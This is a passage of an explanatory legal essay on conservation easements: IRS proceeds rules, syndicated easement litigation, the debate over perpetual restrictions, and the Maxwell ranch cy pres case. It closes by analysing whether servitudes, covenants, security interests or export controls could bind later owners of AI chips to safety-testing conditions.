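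A fixed proportion also reduces the owner's reason to want the easement gone. If a court ended the easement the day after the gift and the owner sold the farm for $1,000,000, the owner would keep 60%, or $600,000, which is what the restricted farm was already worth. But if the town grows, the owner could gain from ending the easement. Suppose that twenty years later the farm is worth $900,000 as farmland and $2,500,000 as building land. The owner's 60% would then be $1,500,000, a gain of $600,000. The formula therefore protects the easement least where the pressure to build is greatest, and there the easement depends mostly on the rule that a court must first find conservation impractical.

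#### Do the owner's new buildings count?

The courts have disagreed about a narrower question, whether the holder shares in the value of buildings that the owner added after the gift. Suppose the state takes the farm for $2,500,000, of which $500,000 is the value of such buildings. A holder with a 40% share receives $1,000,000 if the buildings are included, or $800,000 (40% of $2,000,000) if their value is subtracted first.

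The owner can object that the easement allowed the buildings, the owner paid for them, and the holder would collect $200,000 without contributing to them. The IRS relied on the text, which gives the holder a proportion of "the proceeds" and makes no exception for improvements. Using a percentage also avoids a dispute over how much of the price is due to the buildings. The IRS used this reading to deny entire deductions. In its view, a deed that subtracted the value of improvements promised the holder too little on the day of the gift, whether or not anyone ever extinguished the easement.

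The owners' best argument was procedural. When the Treasury proposed the rule in 1983, the New York Landmarks Conservancy objected that the formula ignored later improvements and would discourage donors. The Treasury adopted the rule without responding to this objection. Federal law requires an agency to respond to significant comments, so the courts had to decide whether the Conservancy's comment was significant.

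In December 2021, the Eleventh Circuit held the IRS's reading of the rule invalid in Hewitt v. Commissioner and refused to apply it to an Alabama family whose deed subtracted the value of later improvements. Less than three months later, the Sixth Circuit upheld the rule in Oakbrook Land Holdings v. Commissioner, a case about land near Chattanooga, Tennessee. The majority thought the Treasury had explained the rule's purpose well enough and did not have to answer each suggestion.

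The Tax Court had also upheld the rule in Oakbrook in 2020, but it reversed itself in *Valley Park Ranch, LLC v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024). The 2016 deed in that case left a court to determine the holder's share unless state or federal law provided otherwise, and had a separate clause for eminent domain. The judges held the regulation's proceeds paragraph invalid because the Treasury had ignored a comment that Caplin & Drysdale's *Tax Court Thoughtfully Reconsiders and Reverses Its Position* (2024) describes as "relevant and significant."

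The law now depends on where the taxpayer lives, because the Tax Court follows the appeals court that would hear the appeal. The rule stands in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, the IRS cannot use the rule against a deed that subtracts the value of improvements. In most other states, the Tax Court will treat the rule as invalid unless the local appeals court has held otherwise. The Supreme Court declined to hear Oakbrook in 2023, so the split remains.

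A donor can avoid the dispute by promising the holder its full percentage of the proceeds, with no deduction for the value of buildings, which satisfies every court. The cases concern only how the deed divides the money, and none of them lets the owner and the holder end a deductible easement without a judge.

### Swapping the protected land

Some owners want a way to move an easement instead of ending it. In 2004 B.V. and Harriet Belk gave a land trust an easement over a golf course of about 185 acres in North Carolina and claimed a deduction of more than $10 million. The deed let them, with the trust's agreement, replace land in the easement with at least as much neighbouring land of equal or greater ecological value.

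The Belks argued that conservation would lose nothing from such a swap. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit denied the entire deduction, even though the Belks had never made a swap. The tax code requires a perpetual restriction on the use of "the real property", and the judges read this as one particular piece of land, fixed at the time of the gift.

The decision makes practical sense, because an appraiser cannot properly value an easement without knowing which land it will cover, and each exchange would reopen the question of whether the new land was as good as the old. But the decision also discourages swaps that would help conservation, such as trading a field beside a new motorway for a wetland. The Fifth Circuit allowed more flexibility in BC Ranch II v. Commissioner (2017). The owners of house sites on a Texas ranch could move the sites' boundaries within the ranch if the trust agreed, and the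 court accepted this because neither the outer boundary nor the amount of protected land would change.

### Syndicated easements

Much of the tax litigation is about how much an easement is worth and has little to do with whether it will last. In a syndicated conservation easement, a promoter finds cheap land, puts it in a partnership and sells shares to investors who want a tax deduction. An appraiser then values the land at many times its price on the grounds that it could have held a resort or a quarry. The partnership donates an easement, and the investors divide the deduction.

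Suppose an investor pays $100,000 and receives a deduction of $400,000. At a tax rate of 37%, the deduction saves $148,000, so the investor makes $48,000 whatever happens to the land. In 2022, Congress targeted this profit by denying the deduction for gifts after December 29 of that year if the amount claimed is more than 2.5 times what the partners invested, as PKF O'Connor Davies' *Tax Court Invalidates Conservation Easement Regulation* (2024) explains. At exactly 2.5 times, the $100,000 investment produces a $250,000 deduction, which saves $92,500, so the investor loses $7,500. The limit has exceptions, including family partnerships and land that the partnership has held for at least three years.

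Courts are still hearing many older cases, in some of which owners claimed many times the value the court allowed. In March 2026 the Tax Court valued an easement over 236 acres at $2,183,000, when the owner had claimed $180,177,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. Tax Court Slashes Conservation Easement Valuation, Upholds IRS Penalties on Overvaluation* (2026). In Piton Holdings, decided in July, it allowed $800,000 against a claim of $41,635,000, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Analysis of Piton Holdings, LLC v. Commissioner*. Appeals have not helped owners much. The Eleventh Circuit upheld large cuts and 40% penalties for two partnerships in March, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Appeals Court Affirms Tax Court’s $37 Million Easement Reduction* (2026). Law360's *Full 11th Circ. Won't Reconsider Ga. Easement Value Cut* reports that in another Georgia case the full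 court declined to reconsider a reduction from $18 million to $1 million.

The IRS (2026) counted more than 1,100 pending easement cases in May. It says the Tax Court has allowed an average of 6% of the claimed deduction and has generally added a 40% penalty. At that rate, the investor with the $400,000 deduction would keep $24,000 of it and owe $139,120 in tax on the rest, plus a penalty of $55,648, before interest.

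The IRS offered to settle eligible cases by disallowing the charitable deduction, allowing a deduction for roughly what the partners had spent, and charging a 10% penalty if they accepted within 90 days. In August the IRS (2026) stopped sending these standard offers because the cases differed too much, although taxpayers can still ask for the same terms. It also announced an Office of Conservation Easements to coordinate its work on valuation, enforcement and settlements.

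### How far a tax penalty keeps an easement permanent

These penalties apply to false valuations and badly written deeds, not to an owner who breaks a valid easement thirty years later. The IRS normally has three years after the donor files a tax return to demand more tax, or six in some cases, and the donor may be dead by the time anyone wants to build. A later owner never claimed the deduction, so has nothing to repay. The holder could lose its tax exemption, but seldom over one bad decision.

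Losing the tax deduction also does not free the land from the easement. In May 2026 the Tax Court held that two partnerships near Atlanta had made valid gifts of easements but had grossly overvalued them, according to Bloomberg Government's *U.S. Tax Court Upholds Conservation Easement Deductions but Sustains Gross Overvaluation Penalties* (2026). The partnerships had bought the properties for $500,000 and $198,000 and claimed deductions of nearly $30 million. The restrictions stayed in force, but the investors no longer had any reason to care about them. In Otero County, by contrast, disappointing tax credits were the reason for ending the easements.

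To qualify for the tax deduction, the donor must include terms in the deed that let only a court end the easement, give the holder a share of the proceeds and, if there is a mortgage, record the lender's agreement to rank behind the easement. Those terms bind later owners even after the IRS is no longer concerned with the deduction. In Roanoke County, The Nature Conservancy received 88.72% of the payment for the 8 acres because a different owner had accepted that formula more than twenty years earlier. But the clause worked because the Conservancy still existed to go to court and claim the money.

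## Should a restriction on land last for ever?

A farmer who signs a perpetual easement restricts how the land can be used long after the farmer's death. Lawyers call this dead-hand control, and some legal scholars think legislatures went too far when they allowed it for conservation.

### The case against perpetuity

Elected officials normally decide how a town uses its land, and voters can replace them. But a landowner and a land trust can permanently restrict how a farm is used without a public hearing and without regard to the town's plan. Gerald Korngold, who has written about privately held easements since 1984, warned in a 2009 article of conflicts between a community and a distant charity that holds easements there. The town might later need the land for a school, a hospital or affordable housing.

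The public also helps pay for these private decisions. In 2003 taxpayers deducted $1.49 billion for conservation and historic easements. The average easement gift was worth $619,727, about three times the average for the next largest type of non-cash gift, which suggests most of the tax benefit went to wealthy people. Korngold still expects courts to enforce the vast majority of easements as written, and thinks the public interest will rarely require a change.

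Julia Mahoney, a law professor at the University of Virginia, objects in principle to permanent restrictions on land in *Land Preservation and Institutional Design* (2008), restating a case she first made in 2002. She argues that a perpetual easement assumes today's owners can identify land that will always deserve protection. But rivers change course and species migrate, so protected land can lose the features that made it worth protecting. Ecological knowledge is also more likely to grow than to shrink. Later generations will therefore make better-informed decisions, which is a reason to leave them more control over land. Their tastes may differ too, and they may wonder why anyone spent so much to keep houses off farmland.

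Although Mahoney accepts that later generations can undo an easement, she expects this to be difficult and expensive. Governments routinely repeal land-use rules and charities routinely sell land they own, but there is no such well-tested way to end an easement.

Climate change makes her objection more pressing. Suppose an easement protects a marsh because a rare bird nests there, and warmer weather drives the bird fifty miles north. The easement still restricts the marsh but no longer protects the bird. James Olmsted, a conservation easement lawyer, writes for the Oregon State Bar that land trusts are using a tool designed for a static world. They must now decide whether to restore ecosystems that the climate has altered, and what to do about migrating species that become invasive where they settle. Some deeds provide for a management plan that can change over time, but Olmsted finds that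 most of these clauses lack detail. The deed's fixed limits may also forbid what the plan recommends. He is not hostile to perpetuity, and has written a rebuttal of Mahoney's position (Olmsted 2008).

Jessica Owley connects the climate problem with housing in her 2026 chapter. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, she argues that easements can exclude people, because they concentrate open space among the already well-off and keep land from being used for affordable homes. She would keep easements but involve more people than the owner and the holder in making them. Deeds would require active care of the land, terms would adapt to new conditions, and officials would plan conservation and housing together.

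In *Reinventing Conservation Easements* (2005), Pidot worries less about permanence than about how badly the system prepares for it. Terms vary almost without limit between deeds, the public cannot reliably find out where easements are, and many holders neglect their duties. Most charitable gifts do some good at once, but an easement is mainly a promise about the future. Pidot fears that later generations will inherit thousands of easements whose terms, holders and locations are hard to determine.

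### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of perpetuity argue that building is usually harder to undo than an easement. A developer can build ten houses on a field within a year, and hardly anyone later clears them to restore the field. In *Protecting the Public Interest and Investment in Conservation*, a reply to Korngold, McLaughlin and Machlis note that he accepts this point for unique environments. They add that land trusts' easements covered only about nine million acres by 2006, less than half of one percent of the land in the 48 contiguous states, while developers built on more than eleven million acres between 1992 and 1997 alone.

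A national average can hide local effects, however. By Korngold's figures, land trusts' easements covered 6.58% of Maine and 6.49% of Vermont in 2005. The national total, including easements held by public bodies, has since passed forty million acres, or about 2% of the country's land.

The argument about reversibility is a good answer to Mahoney, because an unbuilt field leaves later generations free to farm it or build on it. But the argument works only if those generations can end the easement, and it leaves out the houses that developers build elsewhere. Olmsted points out that an easement in the path of development may push building to a less suitable place, so a fair comparison would include the land where the ten houses end up.

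Defenders therefore also rely on the power of courts and governments to end easements that no longer make sense. Thompson, in *The Trouble with Time*, argues that an easement moves the decision about whether to develop from a single landowner to a land trust or representatives of the public. Development becomes less likely, but later generations still make the final decision.

This reply works fairly well for the bird that moved north. If the marsh has lost its conservation value, a court could use cy pres to move the money to habitat where the bird now lives. The reply works less well for a town that is short of homes, because cy pres would not release fields that someone can still farm. The town would have to condemn the easement and pay for it, which is expensive but leaves the decision to a public body.

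Susan French is more cautious in *Perpetual Trusts, Conservation Servitudes, and the Problem of the Future* (2006). She thinks existing doctrines can solve many of the likely problems, but not all. A developer and a holder might collude to end a valuable easement, or a holder might insist on keeping one that has little value left.

Another reply is that later buyers pay less for restricted land. Someone who pays $600,000 for the farm, which would have cost $1,000,000 without the easement, cannot fairly complain about being unable to build. This answers the charge that easements are unfair to later owners, but it doesn't help a family looking for a home in the town, who got no discount.

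Finally, defenders say that donors would not give up so much for a short-term restriction. McLaughlin and Machlis argue that the law respects donors' wishes partly to avoid discouraging future gifts. Pidot's report that limited-term easements are rare seems to support the defenders, but he also notes that these easements earn no federal tax benefits. Their rarity may therefore reflect the tax rules as much as what donors want. Finding out would require Congress to offer some deduction for easements with a long but limited term.

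None of these replies answers Korngold's objection that nobody voted on the restrictions. McLaughlin and Machlis respond to it separately, arguing that land trusts depend on public donations, that attorneys general and the IRS supervise them, and that many places have no effective land-use planning for an easement to bypass. Those are real checks, but a trust's donors are not the same people as a town's voters.

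Massachusetts has a more direct solution, which is to require state and local officials to approve each easement. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy reports that after nearly four decades of this review, the state had more easements than almost any other. But easements held by land trusts covered only 0.91% of the state in 2005. Review has not stopped people from giving easements, though neither figure shows how many gifts it discouraged.

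Pidot's complaints call for standard terms, a public register and compulsory monitoring. A state could require all of these without giving up perpetuity.

### The ranch that nobody could sell

Long before conservation easements existed, people gave land to charities on the permanent condition that it be used for purposes such as hospitals, libraries or parks. In a 2026 Colorado case, a court weighed a dead donor's wishes against present needs.

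Fred Maxwell, who died in 1956, left a 9,733-acre ranch, partly in Colorado and partly in Wyoming, to a foundation linked to what is now Colorado State University. His will, signed in 1945, required the foundation to use the ranch only for "experimental purposes" connected with the university and never to sell it.

The foundation received the deeds in 1975. Over the next decades it ran a cattle business on the ranch and supported studies of newborn calves and of locoweed, a poisonous plant. In 2024 it asked a court to declare both restrictions void, or else to change the will so that the foundation could sell the ranch and pay for research elsewhere. The foundation's president said in a sworn statement that the landscape suited few kinds of research and that the university could not afford the buildings it would need.

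Nobody opposed the request, including the state attorney general, who had received notice. The trial judge still refused it, saying that she had to follow Maxwell's intent and that the university could find creative uses for the ranch, as it had before.

The Colorado Court of Appeals partly reversed her ruling in *In the Matter of Fred L. Maxwell* (Jones, 2026). The court first considered whether the restrictions were void. Courts generally strike down unreasonable limits on an owner's power to sell land. The ban on sale was plainly such a limit, and the ban on other uses had much the same effect, since hardly anyone would buy a ranch usable only for the university's experiments. But most states make an exception for charitable gifts, partly to encourage them, so the court held that both restrictions were valid.

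The court then applied cy pres, which in Colorado lets a court modify a charitable restriction that has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. To show that a restriction is impracticable, a charity needs to prove only a reasonable difficulty in achieving the donor's general aim. The president's evidence met this test, and nothing in the record supported the trial judge's hope that the university could succeed by trying harder. The court ordered changes to the will that let the foundation sell the ranch free of both restrictions, provided it spends the proceeds on experimental research. The foundation may also lease the ranch for wind power if the university uses the turbines for research.

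The foundation had also asked to put a conservation easement on the ranch. The court refused because it could not tell whether an easement would serve "experimental purposes". The court protected Maxwell's interest in research but let the foundation sell the land he had wanted it to keep for ever.

That result may worry people who give easements, because many care most about a particular piece of land. But their restrictions should be harder to undo than Maxwell's. Research on a remote ranch takes staff, buildings and grants, and can fail for lack of any one. An easement mainly requires the owner not to build, which seldom becomes impracticable. It is also unsettled whether Colorado courts would apply cy pres to an easement at all. And the judges heard evidence from only one side, as in the Otero County case, so the decision is weak evidence of how the foundation would have fared against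 a determined opponent.

### Terms, renewals and reviews

A fixed term would answer Mahoney most directly, because the restriction would end without anyone going to court. Suppose the right to build on the farm is worth $400,000 and keeps that value after inflation. If the owner discounts future money at 4% a year, getting the right back in *n* years is worth this much today:

$400,000 ÷ 1.04ⁿ

For a 40-year easement this comes to about $83,000, so the easement costs the owner about $317,000. For a 99-year easement it is about $8,000, so the cost is about $392,000. A donor who chose 99 years would give up 98% as much as one who chose a perpetual easement, but would get no federal deduction. If the right to build gained 2% a year in value after inflation, the cost would fall to about $216,000 for 40 years and $341,000 for 99 years.

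The main weakness of a fixed term is that the land may be too expensive to protect again when the term ends. In an earlier example, the farm was worth $900,000 as farmland after twenty years and $2,500,000 as building land. A trust whose 20-year easement had just expired might have to pay the difference, $1,600,000, to restrict the farm permanently. Trusts could seldom afford this near growing towns, where the land is most at risk. A fixed term makes more sense where the purpose is likely to end anyway, as with a marsh that will probably be under the sea in fifty years.

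Renewable terms give the holder a chance to extend the restriction. According to the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 209* (2025), existing state law allows easements that are perpetual or last at least 15 years, and the parties can renew the shorter ones. If they file the renewal within 15 days after the old term expires, the expiry does not trigger a new property tax assessment. This is a modest reason to renew, but a later owner who wants to build can refuse to sign.

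Regular reviews would avoid giving the owner that veto. A court or public body might review each easement every 30 years and keep it in force unless someone showed good reason to end it. This would help with habitats that move and with French's easements of little value, and would give the public a say, which it seldom has when an easement is made. But each review would also give opponents another chance to end the easement. If each easement had a 5% chance of ending at each review, about 23% would be gone after five reviews. Land trusts would also have to pay for evidence and lawyers every time, and small ones might lose good easements because they could not afford to defend them.

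Citron (2008), in *Incorporating Flexibility into Conservation Easements*, suggests a milder approach in which the deed makes its basic conservation purpose very hard to amend but its detailed rules for the parcel easier to change. A trust could then adjust grazing or planting as the climate changes. This approach would not free the land for housing, because the ban on building is usually central to the easement's purpose.

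States can also limit how long any easement lasts, and North Dakota sets the cap at 99 years. The law, as set out in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1276*, also requires each easement to state its duration. Easements that the federal government acquires for waterfowl breeding areas are limited to 50 years. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *HB 1400* (2025), an act on conservation easements and leaseholds, did not amend the section that contains the cap.

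Legislators elsewhere have tried to copy the idea. SDPB's *Conservation Easement Time Reduction Not Passed* (2014) reports that South Dakota's House of Representatives defeated a 99-year limit on new easements. Supporters had argued that owners accept perpetual restrictions for the tax breaks and are then stuck with them. Montana's 2025 bill would have banned new perpetual easements and capped the rest at 40 years. It would also have prevented easements from limiting agriculture on land farmed within the previous ten years.

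A cap on duration prevents owners from protecting their land permanently, even if they accept the drawbacks, and it rules out the federal deduction for all of them. It also does little for people already living under old restrictions. The Montana bill covered only easements made on or after October 1, 2025, so earlier perpetual easements would have remained perpetual.

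## Could a restriction run with AI chips as an easement runs with land?

Suppose an AI developer owns 10,000 chips and promises an outside steward that nobody will use them to train a large model unless the model passes independent safety tests. A few years later, the developer sells the chips to a competitor that has made no such promise. If the restriction were an easement over a farm, the steward could enforce it against the buyer. But chips are goods, and courts have mostly refused to enforce personal property servitudes, which are restrictions meant to bind later owners of goods.

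### Why restrictions seldom run with goods

Many of the leading cases involved manufacturers that tried to control retail prices. Taddy, an English tobacco company, attached notices to its boxes and invoices that forbade shops to sell below a minimum price. A retailer that had bought the tobacco through a wholesaler ignored the notice, and in 1904 a court ruled for the retailer because such conditions "do not run with goods". In John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman, a 1907 case about a discount seller of medicine, a US appeals court likewise held that a covenant that could bind later owners of land "will not run with or attach to a mere chattel" (a movable item).

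Both sellers knew about the restriction. The judges may have disliked price-fixing, but they rejected the method in general terms. *The New Servitudes* (Van Houweling, 2008) attributes this partly to the time and money it takes to find and understand restrictions. A farm buyer expects to pay for a search of the land records, but nobody would do that for a tin of tobacco, and goods have no general register of restrictions to search. Labels may not help much either. In 1917 the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a notice fixed to record players, remarking that "not one purchaser in many would read such a notice".

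Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, began the academic debate in 1928 with his article *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels*. He asked why the law allowed these restrictions on land but not on goods, where he thought the restrictions could serve useful business purposes. A possible explanation, which he raised but did not endorse, is that land stays with one owner for a long time and is sold after a careful investigation, while goods usually sell quickly. When he returned to the subject in 1956, he was more cautious and wanted courts to examine the social value of a new burden on goods before enforcing it.

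### The English ship cases

English courts were more willing to protect an earlier contract when the goods were a ship. Ships are a better comparison for AI chips than tobacco because ships are expensive and easy to identify, and buyers investigate them before paying.

In De Mattos v. Gibson (1858), a lender took a mortgage over a ship, knowing the owner had already chartered it to someone else. The court stopped the lender from interfering with the charter. Lord Justice Knight Bruce's reasoning, which was not limited to ships, was that a person who acquires property knowing of an earlier contract about its use should not use it in a way that breaks the contract and harms the other party to it.

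The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, relied on his words in 1926. In 1914, Dominion Coal had chartered a ship for ten years. The ship changed hands several times, and the company that acquired it in 1920 argued that it had no contract with Dominion Coal. The Privy Council held that the new owner could not use the ship in ways that conflicted with the charter. But it also noted that the new owner had accepted the charter when it took the ship, and said that anyone enforcing such a restriction must have a continuing interest in the property. MacCormack (1960), in *Privity of Contract*, finds it impossible to tell which of these reasons the decision depended on.

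In Port Line v. Ben Line Steamers (1958), an English trial judge, Mr Justice Diplock, rejected the Privy Council's 1926 decision as wrong. Port Line had chartered a ship until 1957. The owner sold it in 1956 to Ben Line, which knew that there was a charter but had never read it, and chartered it back so that Port Line could keep using it. The government then requisitioned the ship for about three months during the Suez crisis and paid compensation to Ben Line. Port Line claimed the money and lost. Diplock said that even if the 1926 decision were right, its rule would bind only a buyer who actually knew of the charterer's rights, and would only let the charterer stop conflicting uses.

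MacCormack replies that Diplock did not need to reject the earlier case, because a claim for compensation is different from a request to stop a forbidden use. He also thinks Diplock presented his own reluctance to follow that case as a legal requirement. Port Line was a trial judge's ruling, so higher courts were free to disagree with it.

The steward would ask only for an order stopping a buyer who knew about the restriction from putting the chips to a forbidden use, which Diplock thought the rule might allow. The weakness in the steward's position is that it has no interest in the chips. Dominion Coal wanted the ship to carry its coal, but the steward does not want to use the chips. Land trusts once acquired "anchor" parcels to get around this problem. A steward might similarly reserve some computing time on the chips for its own safety tests, though it is hard to predict whether a court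 would accept so small an interest.

### American decisions on each side

Two American courts enforced restrictions against later buyers in 1959, as Scott (2018) describes in *Post-Sale Contractual Restrictions*. In Nadell & Co. v. Grasso, a company bought damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad and agreed to repackage them before resale, to protect the Kraft brand. It sold them to a buyer who put them on sale without repackaging them, and a California appeals court held that the restriction bound that buyer too. In Tri-Continental Financial Corporation v. Tropical Marine Enterprises, a ship was sold on the condition that it not compete with the seller's business on a particular route. A federal appeals court enforced this restriction against a later buyer of the ship.

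Both restrictions protected an existing business. The Nadell court required this, borrowing land law's rule that a restriction must directly benefit some other property. A steward concerned with public safety has no brand or shipping route to protect, so it would be in much the same position as the land trust that has an office in town but no land near the farm.

Nadell has also had little influence. A federal court described it in 2000 as an isolated decision. However, D'Onfro (2024), in *Contract-Wrapped Property*, reports that a California appeals court, in a later dispute over Oscar statuettes, read it as allowing restrictions on goods in some situations.

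Johnson & Johnson lost a case that is closer to what might happen with chips. It sold goods to a trading company, Dal, which promised to distribute them only in Poland. The goods passed through intermediaries to Quality King, which imported them into the United States. A federal appeals court refused to stop the sales because it found too little evidence that Quality King knew, or had reason to suspect, that anything was wrong. The court relied on the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for state laws on the sale of goods, which protects good-faith buyers. The court would not make buyers investigate every previous owner. Used chips can also pass through several dealers, and a steward could lose its rights as soon as one of them failed to mention the restriction.

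### What Lexmark leaves to contract

Once a manufacturer has sold a chip, it cannot use patents on the many inventions in it to control later owners, under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount of about 20% to customers who signed a contract to use each cartridge only once and not to pass the empty cartridge to anyone but Lexmark. Other companies acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them, and Lexmark sued for patent infringement.

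The Supreme Court held that selling an item ends the seller's patent rights in it, even if the seller sets conditions or the sale takes place abroad. Otherwise, the court said, the makers of thousands of parts could sue a shop that repairs and resells used cars.

Lexmark could still enforce its contracts, but only against its own customers, because the companies that refilled the cartridges had signed nothing. The Supreme Court did not decide whether state law could make such a restriction bind later buyers. Scott doubts that courts should allow it, because the Court's objections to burdening goods in trade apply equally to a restriction under state law.

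A steward could try to build a chain of contracts instead. The developer would promise to sell the chips only to buyers who accepted the same restriction and made the same promise about their own buyers. This works until one owner sells without the required term. The steward can then sue that owner, but the chips now belong to someone who promised nothing. If the new owner knew about the contract and deliberately caused the breach, the steward might also sue the new owner for interfering with the contract. D'Onfro warns that such a claim would probably lead to damages, not an order to stop using the goods.

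Leasing avoids the problem, because a company that only leases its chips cannot normally give a buyer ownership of them. But if each chip costs $30,000, the steward would need $300 million to buy all 10,000 and lease them to the developer, which is far more than most charities can afford.

### Should the law allow restrictions on goods?

Robinson (2004), in *Personal Property Servitudes*, argues that the traditional hostility to these restrictions is misguided. Owners are free not to sell at all, so he thinks they should normally be free to sell with conditions. He accepts that there are good reasons to refuse some restrictions, but thinks such reasons are less common than courts have assumed.

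The main objection is that unusual restrictions burden people who have nothing to do with them. Scott repeats an example from the law professors Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, in which someone sells the right to use a watch only on Mondays. If the law recognises this right, everyone who buys a watch has to check that it includes Mondays. The person who created the right does not bear the burden of all that checking. Christina Mulligan, another law professor, uses information costs to defend treating land and goods differently. *An Information-Cost Critique of Chattel Property Servitudes* (Fagundes 2014) summarises her view that the different treatment is a sensible result of differences between the two kinds of property. *Personal Property Servitudes on the Internet of Things* (Mulligan 2016) turns to networked goods such as thermostats and watches, which usually come with terms of service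 or a software licence.

Van Houweling adds two concerns familiar from land: dead-hand control and harm to outsiders (for example, through reduced competition). She notes that each problem is much more serious for some restrictions than for others.

D'Onfro thinks that courts are already using contract law to enforce restrictions on goods against later owners, without noticing that they are doing so. Her main example is Tamko's roofing shingles. Terms on the packaging are meant to bind the roofer who opens it, the homeowner, and anyone who buys the house within the first five years of the warranty. Tamko has repeatedly won when relying on these terms. In one case, a federal appeals court treated the shingles' first buyer as the homeowner's agent, who could accept the contract on the homeowner's behalf. D'Onfro argues that courts should refuse to enforce such terms against later owners, or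 at least apply the stricter rules that govern restrictions on land.

The shingle cases would give only limited help to a steward that printed its restriction on the boxes chips come in. Tamko was defending itself against homeowners' complaints about its product and did not ask a court to stop anyone from using the shingles.

Klerman and Bechtold (2024), in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, want to end the argument over whether to allow or ban all restrictions on goods. They would enforce the useful ones and design institutions to limit the burdens they create. As Donald Kochan describes the plan in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a restriction would be enforceable only if its holder had entered it in a searchable public register like those for ships and cars. A code or electronic tag on the item would lead buyers to the entry. The holder would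 pay fees to register and renew, so restrictions that nobody valued would lapse. The holder would also have to keep its contact details up to date so that an owner could reach it to negotiate a release.

The fees are meant to work like a pollution tax. Someone who creates a restriction makes other people spend time checking for it, and the fee makes the creator take that time into account.

### Would a register work for AI chips?

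The cost of checking is a much weaker objection for AI chips than for watches or tobacco. A $50 search of the register, for example, would cost more than many household goods are worth, but would add less than 0.2% to the price of a $30,000 chip. Companies buy these chips in large batches, so one search could cover thousands of them. The manufacturer already gives each unit a serial number, and a relatively small number of cloud companies and AI developers own much of the supply. A legislature could require a search before any bulk sale without slowing ordinary trade in goods.

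Control by past owners is also less of a concern. Land lasts indefinitely, but chips soon lose value because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity. Large cloud companies have commonly depreciated their servers over about five or six years. A restriction that lasted as long as the chip would therefore constrain its next owner but have little effect on the next generation of people.

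The risk to competition is more serious. A dominant chipmaker could register restrictions that stopped buyers from using a competitor's software and call them safety measures. A law for chips could reduce this risk as the Uniform Conservation Easement Act does for land, by letting only charities and public bodies hold restrictions, and only for listed purposes.

The renewal fees would also need changing for a public-interest steward. At $20 per chip each year, renewing restrictions on 10,000 chips would cost $200,000 a year. A chipmaker protecting its profits could easily afford this, but a charity might have to drop a valuable restriction because the public would benefit from it without paying the charity.

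A register also doesn't show what a chip is doing. A land trust can see a house built on protected land, but from outside the building, a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one. A register also doesn't help much once someone has smuggled the chips to a country whose courts don't recognise it.

Even a perfectly enforced restriction could fail to prevent unsafe training, which is the steward's aim, because the developer can buy or rent other chips. Land easements have no close parallel to this problem, since the farmer's fields are what the easement is meant to protect and they have no substitute. A restriction on 10,000 chips matters only if the developer would struggle to find 10,000 more, or if the restriction covers most of the chips available.

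### Three substitutes that already exist

A steward can make some use of land law, secured lending or export controls even if no legislature recognises servitudes on personal property. Each can bind people who never dealt with the steward, but none does everything an easement does.

#### A covenant on the data centre's land

The developer could record a covenant against the land under its data centre, forbidding anyone to train an untested large model there. The covenant could also give the steward a right to enter and inspect the building. Later owners would find the covenant in the land records, as they would an easement.

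Unlike a restriction on the chips, a covenant on the site covers new chips as the owner replaces old ones. Moving to another site to avoid the covenant is also expensive, since a data centre needs a large electricity supply and cooling as well as a building.

But the covenant doesn't follow the chips when they are moved. A company that buys them and installs them elsewhere has no interest in the restricted land, so the covenant doesn't bind it. The developer could also keep its chips in place and rent computing power from another company for the forbidden work. Where a developer rents its data centre, as many do, the landlord would have to agree to restrict its property for as long as the covenant lasts.

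The conservation easement statutes would not protect this covenant, because AI safety is not among the purposes they cover. In a state that still applies the old common-law rules to restrictions outside those statutes, the steward might need to own an anchor parcel next to the data centre.

#### A security interest in the chips

Creditors can already keep a claim on goods after the debtor sells them. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a debtor can give a creditor a security interest, which lets the creditor seize and sell the goods if the debtor defaults. The creditor files a short public notice, called a financing statement, in the state where the debtor is located. The security interest normally continues when the debtor sells the goods, unless the creditor agreed to a sale free of it.

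The developer could use this to back its promise to the steward. Suppose it agrees to pay $100 million if it trains an untested model on the chips or sells them to a buyer who has not accepted the restriction. It secures the debt with the chips. If it breaks the agreement and doesn't pay, the steward can take the chips, even from a later owner.

One important exception is that a person who buys chips from a dealer in the ordinary course of business takes them free of any security interest the dealer created, even if the creditor has filed its notice. A cloud company selling off old servers may not count as a dealer, but a company that regularly trades in chips would. Another exception is that a bank that lent the money to buy the chips will usually be paid first.

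The steward must also keep its filings up to date. A financing statement lapses after five years unless the steward renews it during the last six months. The steward generally has one year to file in a new state if the chips go to an owner there, and four months if the debtor moves there. The public index lists filings by debtor name, not by chip serial number, so a buyer who does not know the earlier owners can easily miss the filing.

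The security also shrinks as the chips age. Suppose the 10,000 chips cost $300 million and lose 30% of their value each year. After *n* years they are worth:

$300 million × 0.7ⁿ

The chips are worth about $103 million after three years, just enough to cover the $100 million debt. They are worth $72 million after four years and about $50 million after five. By then the developer might rather lose the chips than keep its promise.

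Even a successful seizure would not enforce the restriction as an injunction does. The steward could sell the chips to recover the money, but the buyer would own them free of the restriction unless it made a new promise. A security interest puts a price on breaking the promise, and a wealthy owner may be willing to pay it. Separate rules determine how the security interest is treated if the owner goes bankrupt.

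#### Conditions in export rules

Governments can attach duties to goods without relying on property law. US export controls still apply to certain advanced chips abroad, so a foreign company that resells them to another country may need a licence from the US government even though it never dealt with the American exporter. A licence can also set conditions on where the chips go and who uses them. Because export controls can bind later holders in this way, they come closer to an easement than any private contract does.

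The rules can also change quickly. In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended controls on chips and added controls on the weights of some advanced models. Approved companies running controlled models in a middle group of countries would have had to meet detailed security requirements from 2026 (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). In May 2025, days before companies were due to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

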